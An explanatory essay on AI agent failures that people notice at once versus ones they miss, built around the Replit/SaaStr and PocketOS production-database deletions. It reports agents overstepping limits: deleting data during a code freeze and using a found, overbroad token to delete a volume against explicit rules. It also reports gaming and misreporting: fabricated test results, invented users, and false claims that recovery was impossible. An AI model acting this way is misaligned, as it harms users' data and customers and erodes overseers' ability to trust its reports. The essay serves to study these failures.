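# AI agent failures that users noticed at once, and what they say about the ones nobody notices

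## Loud and silent failures of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as commands, files, browsers and payment accounts, to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. A language model only produces text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's text triggers actions in other software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 695 documented incidents, some with plain chatbots and some with agents that worked largely alone. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database in July 2025. In another, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for a journalist who had only asked where to find cheap ones.

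Failures like these are hard to miss. But an agent can also copy a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, or give a stranger access to a folder, and everything will go on working as before. It is hard to tell whether people notice nearly all the serious mistakes, partly because unnoticed mistakes are not reported, and partly because words like "silent" have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### How an agent changes things

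Most definitions of an agent describe a loop, though they differ in the details. The software developer Simon Willison settled on defining an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how software parses the model's output into actions, tools carry out those actions, and the results go back to the model, which produces its next output.

In a tool call, a model writes a command and the program around the model runs it. Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop asks an agent to remove duplicates from the customer list. The program sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a short piece of text that names a tool, such as one that deletes rows from a database, and specifies which rows to delete. The program runs that command with whatever passwords and permissions the owner has given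 it. The database deletes the rows and returns a line such as "412 rows deleted", which the model uses to choose its next step.

The line "412 rows deleted" confirms only that the command ran. It looks the same whether the rows were duplicates or the shop's 412 best customers. Most broken tool calls produce an error message, a timeout or malformed data, but *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) is about the ones that don't. The database may also treat the agent and the owner alike, since both may use the same password.

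A destructive action deletes or overwrites something and is hard or impossible to undo. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets toolmakers label their tools as read-only or destructive. Its documentation contrasts destructive updates with those that only add something, and a tool that can make changes counts as destructive unless it is labeled otherwise. The labels are hints and are not guaranteed to be accurate. An update that only adds something can still do harm, such as an unwanted order for eggs or an email to the wrong client.

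Destructive actions matter most in a production database, the live database that a running service depends on. If the furniture shop's agent empties the production database, the shop stops selling furniture, whereas emptying a test or staging copy only loses a programmer an afternoon.

### Terms for noticing

A failure is loud if, within minutes or hours, its effects reach someone who can recognize it, without anyone looking for it. Suppose an online shop's agent deletes the orders table at 14:00 while trying to speed up the website. By 14:04, the checkout page is showing errors and a customer is calling.

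A silent failure is one that nobody affected recognizes when it happens, though they may find it later. For example, an agent might merge the records of two customers who are both called Anna Berg, so the shop starts sending one woman's invoices to the other. The site still runs normally, and the customer list looks tidier than before.

The detection delay is the time between the agent's action and the moment a person recognizes that something went wrong. It is four minutes for the deleted orders. For the two Anna Bergs it might be six weeks, until one of them calls to ask about a sofa she never bought. An alert that sits unread in an inbox all weekend does not end the delay. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) likewise defines a failure as silent when an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a human in a form they could act on.

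The detection channel is how someone noticed the failure, such as through an outage, missing data, a bank alert, a log review, or a message from the agent itself. A broken checkout page revealed the deleted orders, and a phone call revealed the merged customer records. Some channels work only if a person goes looking. If the shop runs a nightly check that catches the merged records within two hours, the failure is still silent despite the short delay, because nobody had felt its effects.

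A failure is self-announcing if its effects reveal it or the agent reports it unprompted. If an agent ends its run by telling the owner that it has deleted the orders table, the failure counts as self-announcing, even if no customer has tried to pay yet. An admission in reply to the question "where are my orders?" does not count, because the owner already knew that something was wrong. It would be unwise to rely on agents to report their failures, since *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) documents agents that confidently report a finished task when the state of the underlying system shows otherwise.

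Attribution means establishing that an agent caused a harm someone has already noticed, and which agent it was. Suppose an agent deletes a shop's orders at 14:00. The owner notices at 14:04 but blames her hosting company for two days, until she finds the session that issued the delete command in a log. Detection took four minutes and attribution took two days, but a news report that gives one figure for "discovery" can easily conflate them.

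Deciding what counts as a failure can take some judgment. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard computer engineering reference from 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues measure failure against what a system is for rather than its literal specification. They accept that people may recognize some failures only by their consequences. An agent that wipes a disk by following a badly worded instruction literally has failed by that standard, though its user and developer may still disagree about who was responsible.

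### Loud to whom?

Whether a failure is loud or silent depends on who is watching. Suppose a recruiter sets an agent to contact job candidates, and overnight it sends one of them sixty messages. The candidate notices by morning, but the three parties who could stop it see no sign of a problem. The recruiter sees a note that outreach is complete, the recruiter's employer sees an ordinary amount of outgoing mail, and the model's developer sees requests that all finished without error.

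Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) described incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service in which customers' programs were having problems while the detectors reported a healthy system. For example, a server may stop handling requests while a separate part of it keeps sending its regular "still alive" signal. They named this pattern differential observability, meaning that a failure affects one party but is invisible to the party responsible for detecting it. The customer and the detector can each either see a problem or miss it, and the most dangerous of the four combinations is when only the customer sees it, because then nobody starts a repair.

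Wang and colleagues point out that the person who delegates a task to an agent, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people, and that the person harmed may have had no way of dealing with the agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe a similar split in the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account was behind it, while the company that hosts the model has logs tied to accounts but does not see what the agent did outside its systems. So a victim can notice harm at once, and even block it, without being able to identify whose agent it was.

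The agent is also an observer, in the limited sense that it receives tool results and may react to them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) calls a fault loud if it reaches the agent as an explicit error, and quiet if it reaches the agent as a plausible wrong value. A fault that is loud in this sense can still be silent to the user if the agent works around the error badly and reports success. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, take a company's standard monitoring as the observer, so a failure is loud if it sets off the usual alarms. Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that stops and delivers nothing, which most users would notice very quickly. None of these usages is wrong, but figures based on different usages cannot be added together.

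A failure's visibility also changes over time. Huang and colleagues describe a typical path from a small hidden fault, through a stage that customers notice but detectors miss, to a collapse that everyone sees. A memory leak, where a program slowly uses up a machine's memory, often follows this path. If an agent introduces a leak and the server crashes three weeks later, the crash is loud, but the failure began silently and took three weeks to detect.

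### Three meanings of "silent"

Sometimes "silent" means that the user did not notice. The furniture shop owner does not know that she has merged two customers' records, and if you asked her, she would say the job went well.

Users sometimes notice an agent's failure but give no sign of it. If an agent books the wrong train and the traveller rebooks by hand without telling anyone, the developer sees what looks like a satisfied customer. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) counts a failure as invisible if the user gave no overt indication of a problem. By that measure, 79% of the failures in a sample of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 were invisible. This figure includes both people who missed the mistake and people who saw it and said nothing. In the most common type, the "walkaway", the user abruptly leaves and may have either believed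 a wrong answer or given up on it. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only once, which left little room for a complaint; among the longer ones, the invisible share fell to 50%. Language models did the labelling, and the conversations were chats, not agents changing files or spending money. The 79% figure should therefore not be applied to agents or read as the share of failures that people failed to notice.

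Some silent failures are never discovered. Suppose an agent sorting job applications drops one because it misread a date. The applicant assumes that she lost to someone better, and the employer hires someone else. No list of incidents can contain such a case. Wu says that his own record includes only failures that somebody eventually found and wrote up. Researchers can learn about the rest only indirectly, by planting known mistakes and counting how many of them people catch, or by picking agent runs at random and checking them thoroughly.

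The wrong train was a loud failure under the definition above because the traveller noticed it, even though they did not report it. The merged customers and the dropped application are both silent failures, and only the merged customers have much chance of appearing in anyone's data.

### Severity is a separate question

A big mistake can go unnoticed. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures separately by whether the system signals them to its users and by how bad the consequences are. Invented examples are enough to show that minor and serious failures can each be signaled or silent.

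| | People notice within hours | Nobody notices at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | An agent deletes a clinic's production database, and reception cannot open a single appointment. | An agent changes a sharing setting, and anyone with a link can read the clinic's patient files. Appointments run as usual. |
| **Mild** | An agent orders two printer cartridges instead of one, and the charge appears on the owner's phone. | An agent files one receipt under the wrong month, in a folder that nobody opens. |

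The top row suggests why people intuitively expect severe failures to be visible. In the clinic's deletion, the missing files are both the harm and what alerts people to it. In an exposure, the files are all still in place, and nobody at the clinic has lost anything they need that day. Avižienis and colleagues grade severity by a different measure for each kind of harm: how long an outage lasts, what sort of information leaks, or how far data are corrupted. Of these, only an outage interrupts people more or less by definition.

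Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures are the worst, which is nearly the reverse of the intuition. They reason that silent failures persist and do damage, while loud ones get noticed and fixed. They considered making severity a separate part of their classification but dropped it because, in their view, detectability almost entirely determines severity. Their evidence is thin for a general claim, since their catalog has only five entries and covers the software that routes requests to models, not the actions of agents. The argument is also somewhat circular. If severity includes all the damage done before discovery, silent failures will rank worst almost automatically because they take longer to discover. A fair comparison would rate each failure by what the agent destroyed, spent or exposed, as though every failure had taken equally long to discover.

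### The claim, in two strengths

The strong form of the claim is that users almost always notice severe agent errors at once. One silent disaster would not refute it. But if "almost always" means at least nineteen times out of twenty, three severe failures that users missed would be enough to refute it, even alongside forty that they noticed at once. For each silent failure that comes to light, there are probably others that have not, but companies also conceal loud failures, so the true ratio could be higher or lower. The best evidence for the strong form would be repeated, thorough checks of randomly chosen agent runs in which people already knew about every severe error found.

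The weak form is that people notice severe errors more often than mild ones. It can be true even if the strong form is badly false. If people notice 40% of severe errors and 10% of mild ones, the weak form holds, but 60% of severe errors go unnoticed. Evidence against the weak form would be a set of errors, collected whether or not anyone had noticed them, in which severe errors were caught no more often than mild ones. Severe and mild errors would also have to be checked for about equally closely. Companies watch a production database more closely than a folder of receipts, so a difference in noticing might come from the monitoring rather than the severity of the error.

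Public cases are a poor substitute for such a set because of selection, meaning that some failures enter the public record and others do not. Suppose that of 100 severe failures, 20 are loud and 80 are silent. All 20 loud ones make the news, and people later discover and report 5 of the silent ones. Loud failures would then make up 80% of the reported cases (20 of 25), when their true share is 20%. Mild failures hardly enter the record because people rarely write about them, which leaves almost nothing to compare when testing the weak form.

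The public record also lacks a base rate, the number of failures of a given kind divided by the number of agent tasks in which they could have occurred. Five wrongful deletions in 50,000 tasks would be one in 10,000, and five in 500 would be one in 100, but the news would carry the same five stories in both cases. Wang and colleagues treat the counts from their 695 incidents as a record of what people have reported, not of how often agents fail in use.

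## Replit's agent and the SaaStr database, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it, a practice developers call vibe coding. On 10 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder rather than a programmer, started using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run subscription software businesses. The app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin posted about the project on X almost every day, and about a week in, he posted that the agent had deleted the database.

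Those posts, with their screenshots of the agent's messages, are the main evidence for what happened. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. These omissions matter most when judging whether the agent reported what it had done before he asked.

### The week before the deletion

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) arranges the posts by date. Lemkin expected to need 30 days to reach a release candidate, a version nearly ready for customers. By 12 July he was spending about 80% of his time testing, which meant clicking around the app and telling the agent what was broken. On 13 July the app stopped working, and he kept having to fix the same faults. He also noticed that the agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten data without asking. More made-up data turned up on 14 July.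 The next day he began isolating each day's changes to try to protect what already worked.

Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes a 16 July post in which SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. That same day, the agent admitted in a message he posted that it had been making up test results.

Lemkin then tried to impose a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes a program, usually so that people can test it. A file in the project told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show him every proposed change first. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, his company's account, counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. But these were only instructions to the model, and nothing in Replit's software blocked commands that violated them. Lemkin also had not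 realized that the app's preview and live version shared a database, so any change the agent made to the data while building the app also changed the live records.

### How Lemkin noticed

His summary for day nine, dated 18 July, puts the deletion at the end of the previous day, after he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* says Lemkin described the loss on the evening of Thursday 17 July, but the posts reproduced in *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), from the Indian news site LatestLY, are dated Friday 18 July. A difference in time zones would explain the discrepancy. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

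The accounts of how Lemkin found out are harder to reconcile. A Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says he returned to the project after ordering the freeze and found the records gone. Lemkin himself says, in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), that he "caught it when our batch processing failed" and then pushed the agent to explain. A batch process works through many records in one run, so an empty database could easily break it. However, his previous sentence was about false test results, and "it" may refer to those. In a third version, the agent's confession, Lemkin objected immediately with "No" and "Stop" but was too late. If that is accurate, he was at the keyboard when the agent ran the command or very soon afterwards.

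In all of these versions, Lemkin found the damage while using the app normally. He had been working on it that day and was posting about the loss by the evening, so he probably noticed the deletion within a few hours.

The agent's explanation doesn't help establish how long the delay was, because it isn't quite consistent. The agent said it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database and had then run `npm run db:push`. This kind of command changes a database's structure to match the program's code, and it can delete data in the process. If the database was already empty, something else had removed the records, perhaps an earlier command and perhaps hours before. If the records were still there, the queries that returned nothing were faulty, and `npm run db:push` deleted the records.

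When a model explains why it did something, it generates new text, which can be plausible without being accurate. Industry analyst Torsten Volk made a similar point about vibe coding in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, saying that a model predicts what "sounds right". The agent's talk of panic is therefore poor evidence of what went wrong inside it.

### Whether the agent reported the deletion

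The agent told Lemkin that the data was missing, but apparently did not say at first that it had deleted the data. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent said that the system had worked when he last logged in, that the database now appeared empty, and that something must have happened in between to clear the data. The article follows this with the agent's confession about `npm run db:push`. It doesn't show what Lemkin typed between the two messages, so readers can get the impression that the agent volunteered the confession.

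Other reporters include Lemkin's side of the conversation. Fortune wrote that, when questioned, the agent admitted running unauthorized commands, and Runtime also wrote that the admission came in response to Lemkin asking what had happened. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* gives the same order of events as 80 Level, and adds that the agent confirmed after further questions that it had deleted the whole database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of those questions, which begins "So you deleted our entire database". The agent answered yes, but Lemkin's wording suggests he already knew, so this was probably not the first admission.

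The agent therefore most likely admitted the deletion only when asked. Lemkin's statement "I pushed Replit to explain why" supports this, and none of these accounts describes an unprompted admission, but we can't be certain because his prompts are missing. The deletion was still self-announcing because its effects revealed it, not because the agent reported it.

Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion. The message about an unexplained empty database would fit that description, since it suggested that something unknown had happened between sessions. But the model could also have guessed because the relevant command was no longer in the text it was working from. The agent later named the exact command and the rule it had broken, which suggests that the information was available to it somewhere, but doesn't show that the model was using it when it produced the first message.

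The agent's confession was also unreliable. It claimed to have destroyed "months of work" on an app that Lemkin had started the week before, although some of the contact data may have been older. When he asked it to score the damage, it answered 95 out of 100. He also had it write an apology letter to Replit's team, and later complained that the letter was full of half-truths and left out the worst facts.

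### The quieter failures

Several things had gone wrong in the project without breaking it outright. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by day four the agent had produced fake reports, invented people, and built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app look as if it worked. A fault like this is difficult for a non-programmer to find. In an app that is supposed to match executives to companies, for example, a fake algorithm could produce matches that look believable to someone clicking through the pages.

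The test results had the same problem. A unit test is a small automatic check that one part of a program gives the right answer. The agent had used hardcoded data (values typed directly into the program) where the test needed the app's actual data. Such a test can pass whether or not the app works. On 17 July, before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had been covering up bugs all day with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test. heise online describes a report on the system's performance that falsely showed almost everything working.

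Nobody has published when the agent did these things, so the delays can only be bounded. For the first three rows below, the longest possible delay is measured from 10 July, when the project started.

| Failure | Lemkin knew by | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people and overwritten records | 13 July | Three days |
| Substitute algorithm | 13 July | Three days |
| Test results based on hardcoded data | 16 July | Six days |
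| False reports and a misreported unit test | 17 July | Less than a day, if the agent produced them that day |
| False claim that the data was beyond recovery | 18 July | About a day |

These delays were short partly because Lemkin spent most of his time looking for faults. The app was also visibly malfunctioning by 13 July, which gave him a reason to look harder. Someone who trusted the reports and tested less might not have noticed the invented people in the database for weeks.

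Accounts differ on whether the agent invented records to hide the deletion. SFist, a San Francisco news site, describes the fabricated reports and user data as an attempt to cover it up. That cannot be true of the invented people Lemkin noticed on 13 July, four days before the deletion. The confusion is understandable, because on 17 July Lemkin accused the agent of covering up bugs, and then of hiding the deletion as well. LatestLY reports that the agent fabricated 4,000 fictional users but does not say when. Some of them could have been invented after the deletion, but none of the posts quoted in these reports shows the agent doing so.

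### The claim that nothing could be restored

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. It also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin believed this at first and wrote that he would never trust Replit again. By the next day he had found that the rollback worked and restored the records.

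The agent's claim contradicted Replit's public quick-start guide, which The Stack found described a rollback that included database changes. The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read it. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and SFist reports that Replit put the claim down to "hallucination", a model's confident statement that has no basis. Missing documentation seems enough to explain the error without any attempt to deceive. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong.

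The false claim that recovery was impossible was the failure in the project that could most easily have stayed hidden. The deletion broke the app, and the invented people were visible in the database. But if Lemkin had accepted the claim, he would have rebuilt the database by hand, and nothing in the app would have shown him that the work was unnecessary. He found out only because somebody tried the rollback anyway.

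### Replit's response

Masad contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July. In a post dated 20 July, he confirmed that Replit's agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". Until then, the public evidence that the agent was responsible had come mostly from the agent's own messages. Masad promised a refund and an investigation into the causes of the failure.

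Replit's main fix was to give each app separate development and production databases and to keep the agent in the development one by default. It began rolling this out over the weekend and announced a beta on Monday 21 July, with existing apps to follow automatically over the next few weeks. The company also required the agent to search Replit's documentation, which should make another false claim about rollback less likely. Masad pointed to an existing one-click restore for a whole project and said Replit was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

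Lemkin called these "mega improvements", but according to SaaStr's account, a planning mode would not truly enforce a code freeze. A user who leaves that mode to get work done must again rely on instructions to the agent. The announced changes also do little about failures that are harder to notice. An agent confined to a development database can still fill it with invented people or write a test that passes whether or not the code works. SaaStr's account lists human code review and enforced testing among the things still missing from vibe coding platforms in general.

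The severity of the deletion is debatable. The Stack called "production" a grand word for what it saw as a quickly made pet project, and Runtime reported that no actual user data was harmed. Lemkin himself described the app as a demo, according to heise online, though the data was real and he had spent about 100 hours on the work. The rollback limited the lasting damage. The same command on a database without a backup would have been just as easy to notice but would have done far more lasting damage.

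Lemkin kept using Replit. In a later article for SaaStr, he reported building more than ten production apps with such tools, but warned that the agent was a "pathological liar" and would hallucinate every day.

### What the deletion brought to light

Lemkin had already posted about the agent's quieter failures, the invented people and the faked tests, before it deleted the database. The deletion brought them to wider attention. His thread about it drew almost 2.5 million views, according to Athrappully, and journalists then went back through his earlier posts. Gil, Rebholz and TechTarget all wrote about the fabricated data in articles prompted by the deletion. Without it, probably only people who read Lemkin's posts would have known about those failures.

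That public record also includes only what Lemkin could find. He tested the app by using it and asking the agent questions, but the agent had already given him false answers about its tests, its reports and the backup. If the agent left faults in the code that did not show on the screen, neither method was likely to reveal them.

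## The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

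This case has firmer evidence than the SaaStr deletion. Railway, the database's host, published its own account, which includes the same command that Crane posted. Crane later went through his rules file and the agent's session log on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

### From a mismatched credential to an empty disk

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of PocketOS's systems, when it hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a program received a different password or key from the one it expected. Crane doesn't say which credential was wrong. The agent could have stopped and asked him for the right one.

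Instead, the agent set out to delete a volume at Railway. A volume is a disk that a hosting company attaches to a running program, and a database keeps its files on one. It isn't obvious why deleting a disk would fix a credential problem. A commenter on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, suggested that agents are too eager to solve problems by starting over.

To delete the volume, the agent needed Railway's API, which lets programs send commands to Railway. Each request must include a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a site. Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes.

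The agent then sent Railway a single request over the internet using `curl`, a standard program for doing so. The request contained the token, the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, a string beginning `3d2c42fb`. The visible part of that ID doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without a confirmation step. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

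The backups appeared to have been deleted too. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane concluded that they had been stored on the same disk as the data. The newest copy he could restore was three months old.

Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, that the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway had already built delayed deletion, which Abdelwahab had described in an earlier post, but the agent used an older API call that bypassed it.

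Some later accounts get parts of this wrong. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database both give 24 April, a Friday, which matches Crane's post. VibecodedThis's *A Cursor Agent Deleted PocketOS's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says the agent was working in production when it found the mismatch, but it was working in staging. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is labeled as AI-generated, blames a misinterpreted task, although nobody had given the agent a task that involved deletion. ServiceNow calls the key a "production token", which suggests that it was made for the live service. According to Abdelwahab, it was an account-scoped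 token, which gave access to everything in the customer's account.

### How and when Crane noticed

The public record does not show when or how Crane discovered the deletion. The best indication of timing is his statement that "within 10 minutes" he had notified Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions publicly on X. The order of his post suggests he was counting from the deletion, which would mean he noticed it in less than ten minutes. But he may have been counting from when he found out, in which case the delay is unknown.

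Crane was probably at the keyboard when the agent deleted the database. In a later post quoted in the Hacker News discussion, he wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in plan mode, a Cursor setting meant to keep the agent read-only until the user approves its plan. Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds*, a weaker source, also says the deletion happened mid-conversation. Promotional text in ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* says he watched the agent delete the database, but that may be a figure of speech.

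Crane might have learned of the deletion by seeing the command in the session, reading a message from the agent, or finding that his software had stopped working. His published exchange with the agent begins after he knew, with him asking why the agent had done it, so we can't tell whether the agent reported the deletion before he asked. The deletion was hard to miss in any case, because the missing database soon affected people who depended on it.

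Railway's systems apparently raised no alarm. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request like one from a CI pipeline, an automated script that tests and installs new code. From Railway's side, a customer with a valid token was deleting its own disk. Cooper seems to have learned of the problem from Crane, and replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible."

### Saturday at the rental counters

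On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Three months of reservations were missing, along with the accounts of businesses that had recently signed up for PocketOS. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records at Stripe, which processed their payments.

The loss also caused a billing problem that was easier to miss. Stripe was still charging PocketOS's newest customers, even though their accounts were missing from the database Crane had restored from the old backup. He expected the cleanup to take weeks. A rental company busy with missing bookings might not have checked whether it was still paying for an account that no longer existed.

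Both the OECD and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* report a 30-hour outage. Crane's post describes a "30-hour timeline", but the 30-plus hours were how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working again, with large gaps in their records. He didn't say how long the outage lasted.

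### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted one of PocketOS's rules, an instruction in capital letters never to guess, and admitted that it had guessed. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether the volume was shared with production.

The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a disk through a hosting company's API. The agent reasoned that the deletion was far worse than the examples in the rule. ServiceNow describes a broader ban on destructive commands in the project's rules file, which would have covered the deletion.

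Crane called the answer a confession and presented it as the agent's on-the-record admission that it had broken every rule. But like the Replit agent's account of its panic, it is text that a model generated after the event. ServiceNow pressed Crane on whether he had asked the question in the original session or a new one. In a new session, the model would have been interpreting what had happened without the original conversation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* also warns that some of the reconstruction relies on the AI's own reporting.

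That warning applies mainly to the claim that the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, which depends at least partly on the agent's own explanation. The claim is plausible, but the command alone can't confirm it. Railway has confirmed the command and the token, so neither depends on the agent's explanation.

### How PocketOS got its data back

At the end of Crane's post of 25 April, PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup and its customers were filling the gaps by hand. On Sunday he added that Cooper had messaged him to say Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates this update to Monday 27 April, a difference that time zones could explain. In Railway's statement that Tuesday, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data." So the reports of manual reconstruction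 and of a full restore are both correct, but they describe different stages of the recovery.

It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that the API call also deleted the backups' entries, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer. Crane had good reason, based on Railway's documentation, to believe that the ordinary backups had been destroyed with the volume. He was wrong if Railway restored those backups, but he may have been right if it used the disaster backups. Cooper mentioned both kinds in his statement to Leib but did not say which his team had restored.

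Cooper also confirmed that the restore took 30 minutes from when he connected with Crane. By then, about two days had passed since the deletion. Crane credited Cooper with acting quickly "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with Crane's earlier post, where he quoted Cooper's reply on X and then complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. Cooper may not have realized at first that his staff had been unable to give Crane an answer.

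The restore would also have left PocketOS with two sets of records, those from before the deletion and any bookings customers had entered since. Neither Crane's update nor Railway's statement explains how the records were combined.

### The dispute over responsibility

Crane put much of the blame on Railway. He objected that its API could delete a production volume without confirmation, that it stored backups on the same disk as the data, and that every token was "effectively root", with unlimited access. He also pointed out that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new way to connect AI agents to its platform.

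Cooper responded in his statement to Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions to call an old part of the API. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway did offer narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment within a project, but conceded that it had not made the choice clear and that the easiest option gave more access than the job required. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

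Crane was wrong to say that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where they work rather than what they can do there. The only option he describes that has finer permissions is a login system for outside apps. Crane thought he had a token that could only manage domains, but Railway does not appear to have offered one.

Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Several Hacker News commenters objected that an API has nobody on the other end to type "DELETE", and that an agent would answer yes if asked. One commenter had built a two-step version, in which the first request returns a list of what would be deleted and a code that the second request must include. A person can check the list before the second request, but an agent with access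 to the code could send that request too. A text message would be harder for an agent to get around, although it would also interrupt legitimate scripts that delete things.

Crane complained that Cursor had advertised protections that didn't work. In its documentation, Cursor promised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. He also cited an incident in December 2025, when a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how plan mode was enforced. If the agent was in plan mode when it deleted the volume, that protection failed again. One Hacker News commenter suspected Crane of lying about this, while others had seen agents edit files in similar modes. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Leib had asked both for comment, so there is no reply from either to weigh against Crane's account.

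Crane said less about the model. He stressed that it was Anthropic's flagship because he expected people to argue that he should have bought a better one, and he left the model's responsibility for a later article. ServiceNow argues that the model "didn't fail" and that the systems around it did. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so this conclusion suits its business. It also understates the model's part in the failure, since the model had instructions not to guess and sent an irreversible command without checking what it would delete. Still, the command would have failed, whichever model sent it, if the token had not had permission to delete volumes.

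Many critics on Hacker News blamed Crane because his company had left a powerful token where an agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway. A common rule is to keep three copies of important data on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different location. Some critics also claimed that staging and production shared the volume, in which case even a token limited to staging might have deleted it. They may have inferred this from the agent's explanation, but the agent only wrote that it had not checked. Clauday describes a clear separation between the staging and production keys, but that doesn't show whether the volume was shared.

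Crane said in his defense that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. "I thought we were protected," he told Leib. Some commenters sympathized, arguing that customers have to trust their suppliers' promises at some point. This defense is reasonable for the token, since even Railway admits that its design was confusing. It is weaker for the backups, because Railway had documented the risk and an independent copy would have protected PocketOS no matter what deleted the original.

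### If the guess had hit something less important

Suppose the agent had made the same guess about a volume that no program was using. On Railway's support forum, meirelon reports in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that such volumes don't appear in the dashboard, because it shows each volume on the card of the service that uses it. mre-scrum-master reports the same problem in *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard*. Deleting one of these volumes would have broken nothing and changed nothing in Crane's dashboard. He could have noticed only by reading the agent's messages or logs, or by checking a list of volumes elsewhere.

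Deleting the volume would hardly matter if it was empty. But it might have held the only scans of old rental contracts, and nobody would have missed them until a customer disputed a charge a year later. Railway's new 48-hour delay would not have helped, because it only saves data if someone notices the deletion within those 48 hours.

The reverse could also happen. meirelon complained that Railway's API reported deleting an unused volume that was still there. An agent that relied on that reply would tell its user the volume was gone, and the user would have little reason to check.

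A few altered rows in the production database could be even harder to trace. If the agent had tried to fix a fault by changing the return dates on five bookings, PocketOS would have kept working, and Crane would probably have seen nothing unusual. The first person to notice might have been a customer whose rental car was still out with someone else. The clerk would probably have blamed a colleague's typing, so nobody would have connected the mistake with an agent. If the agent had instead changed a few prices by a dollar or two, perhaps nobody would ever have noticed.

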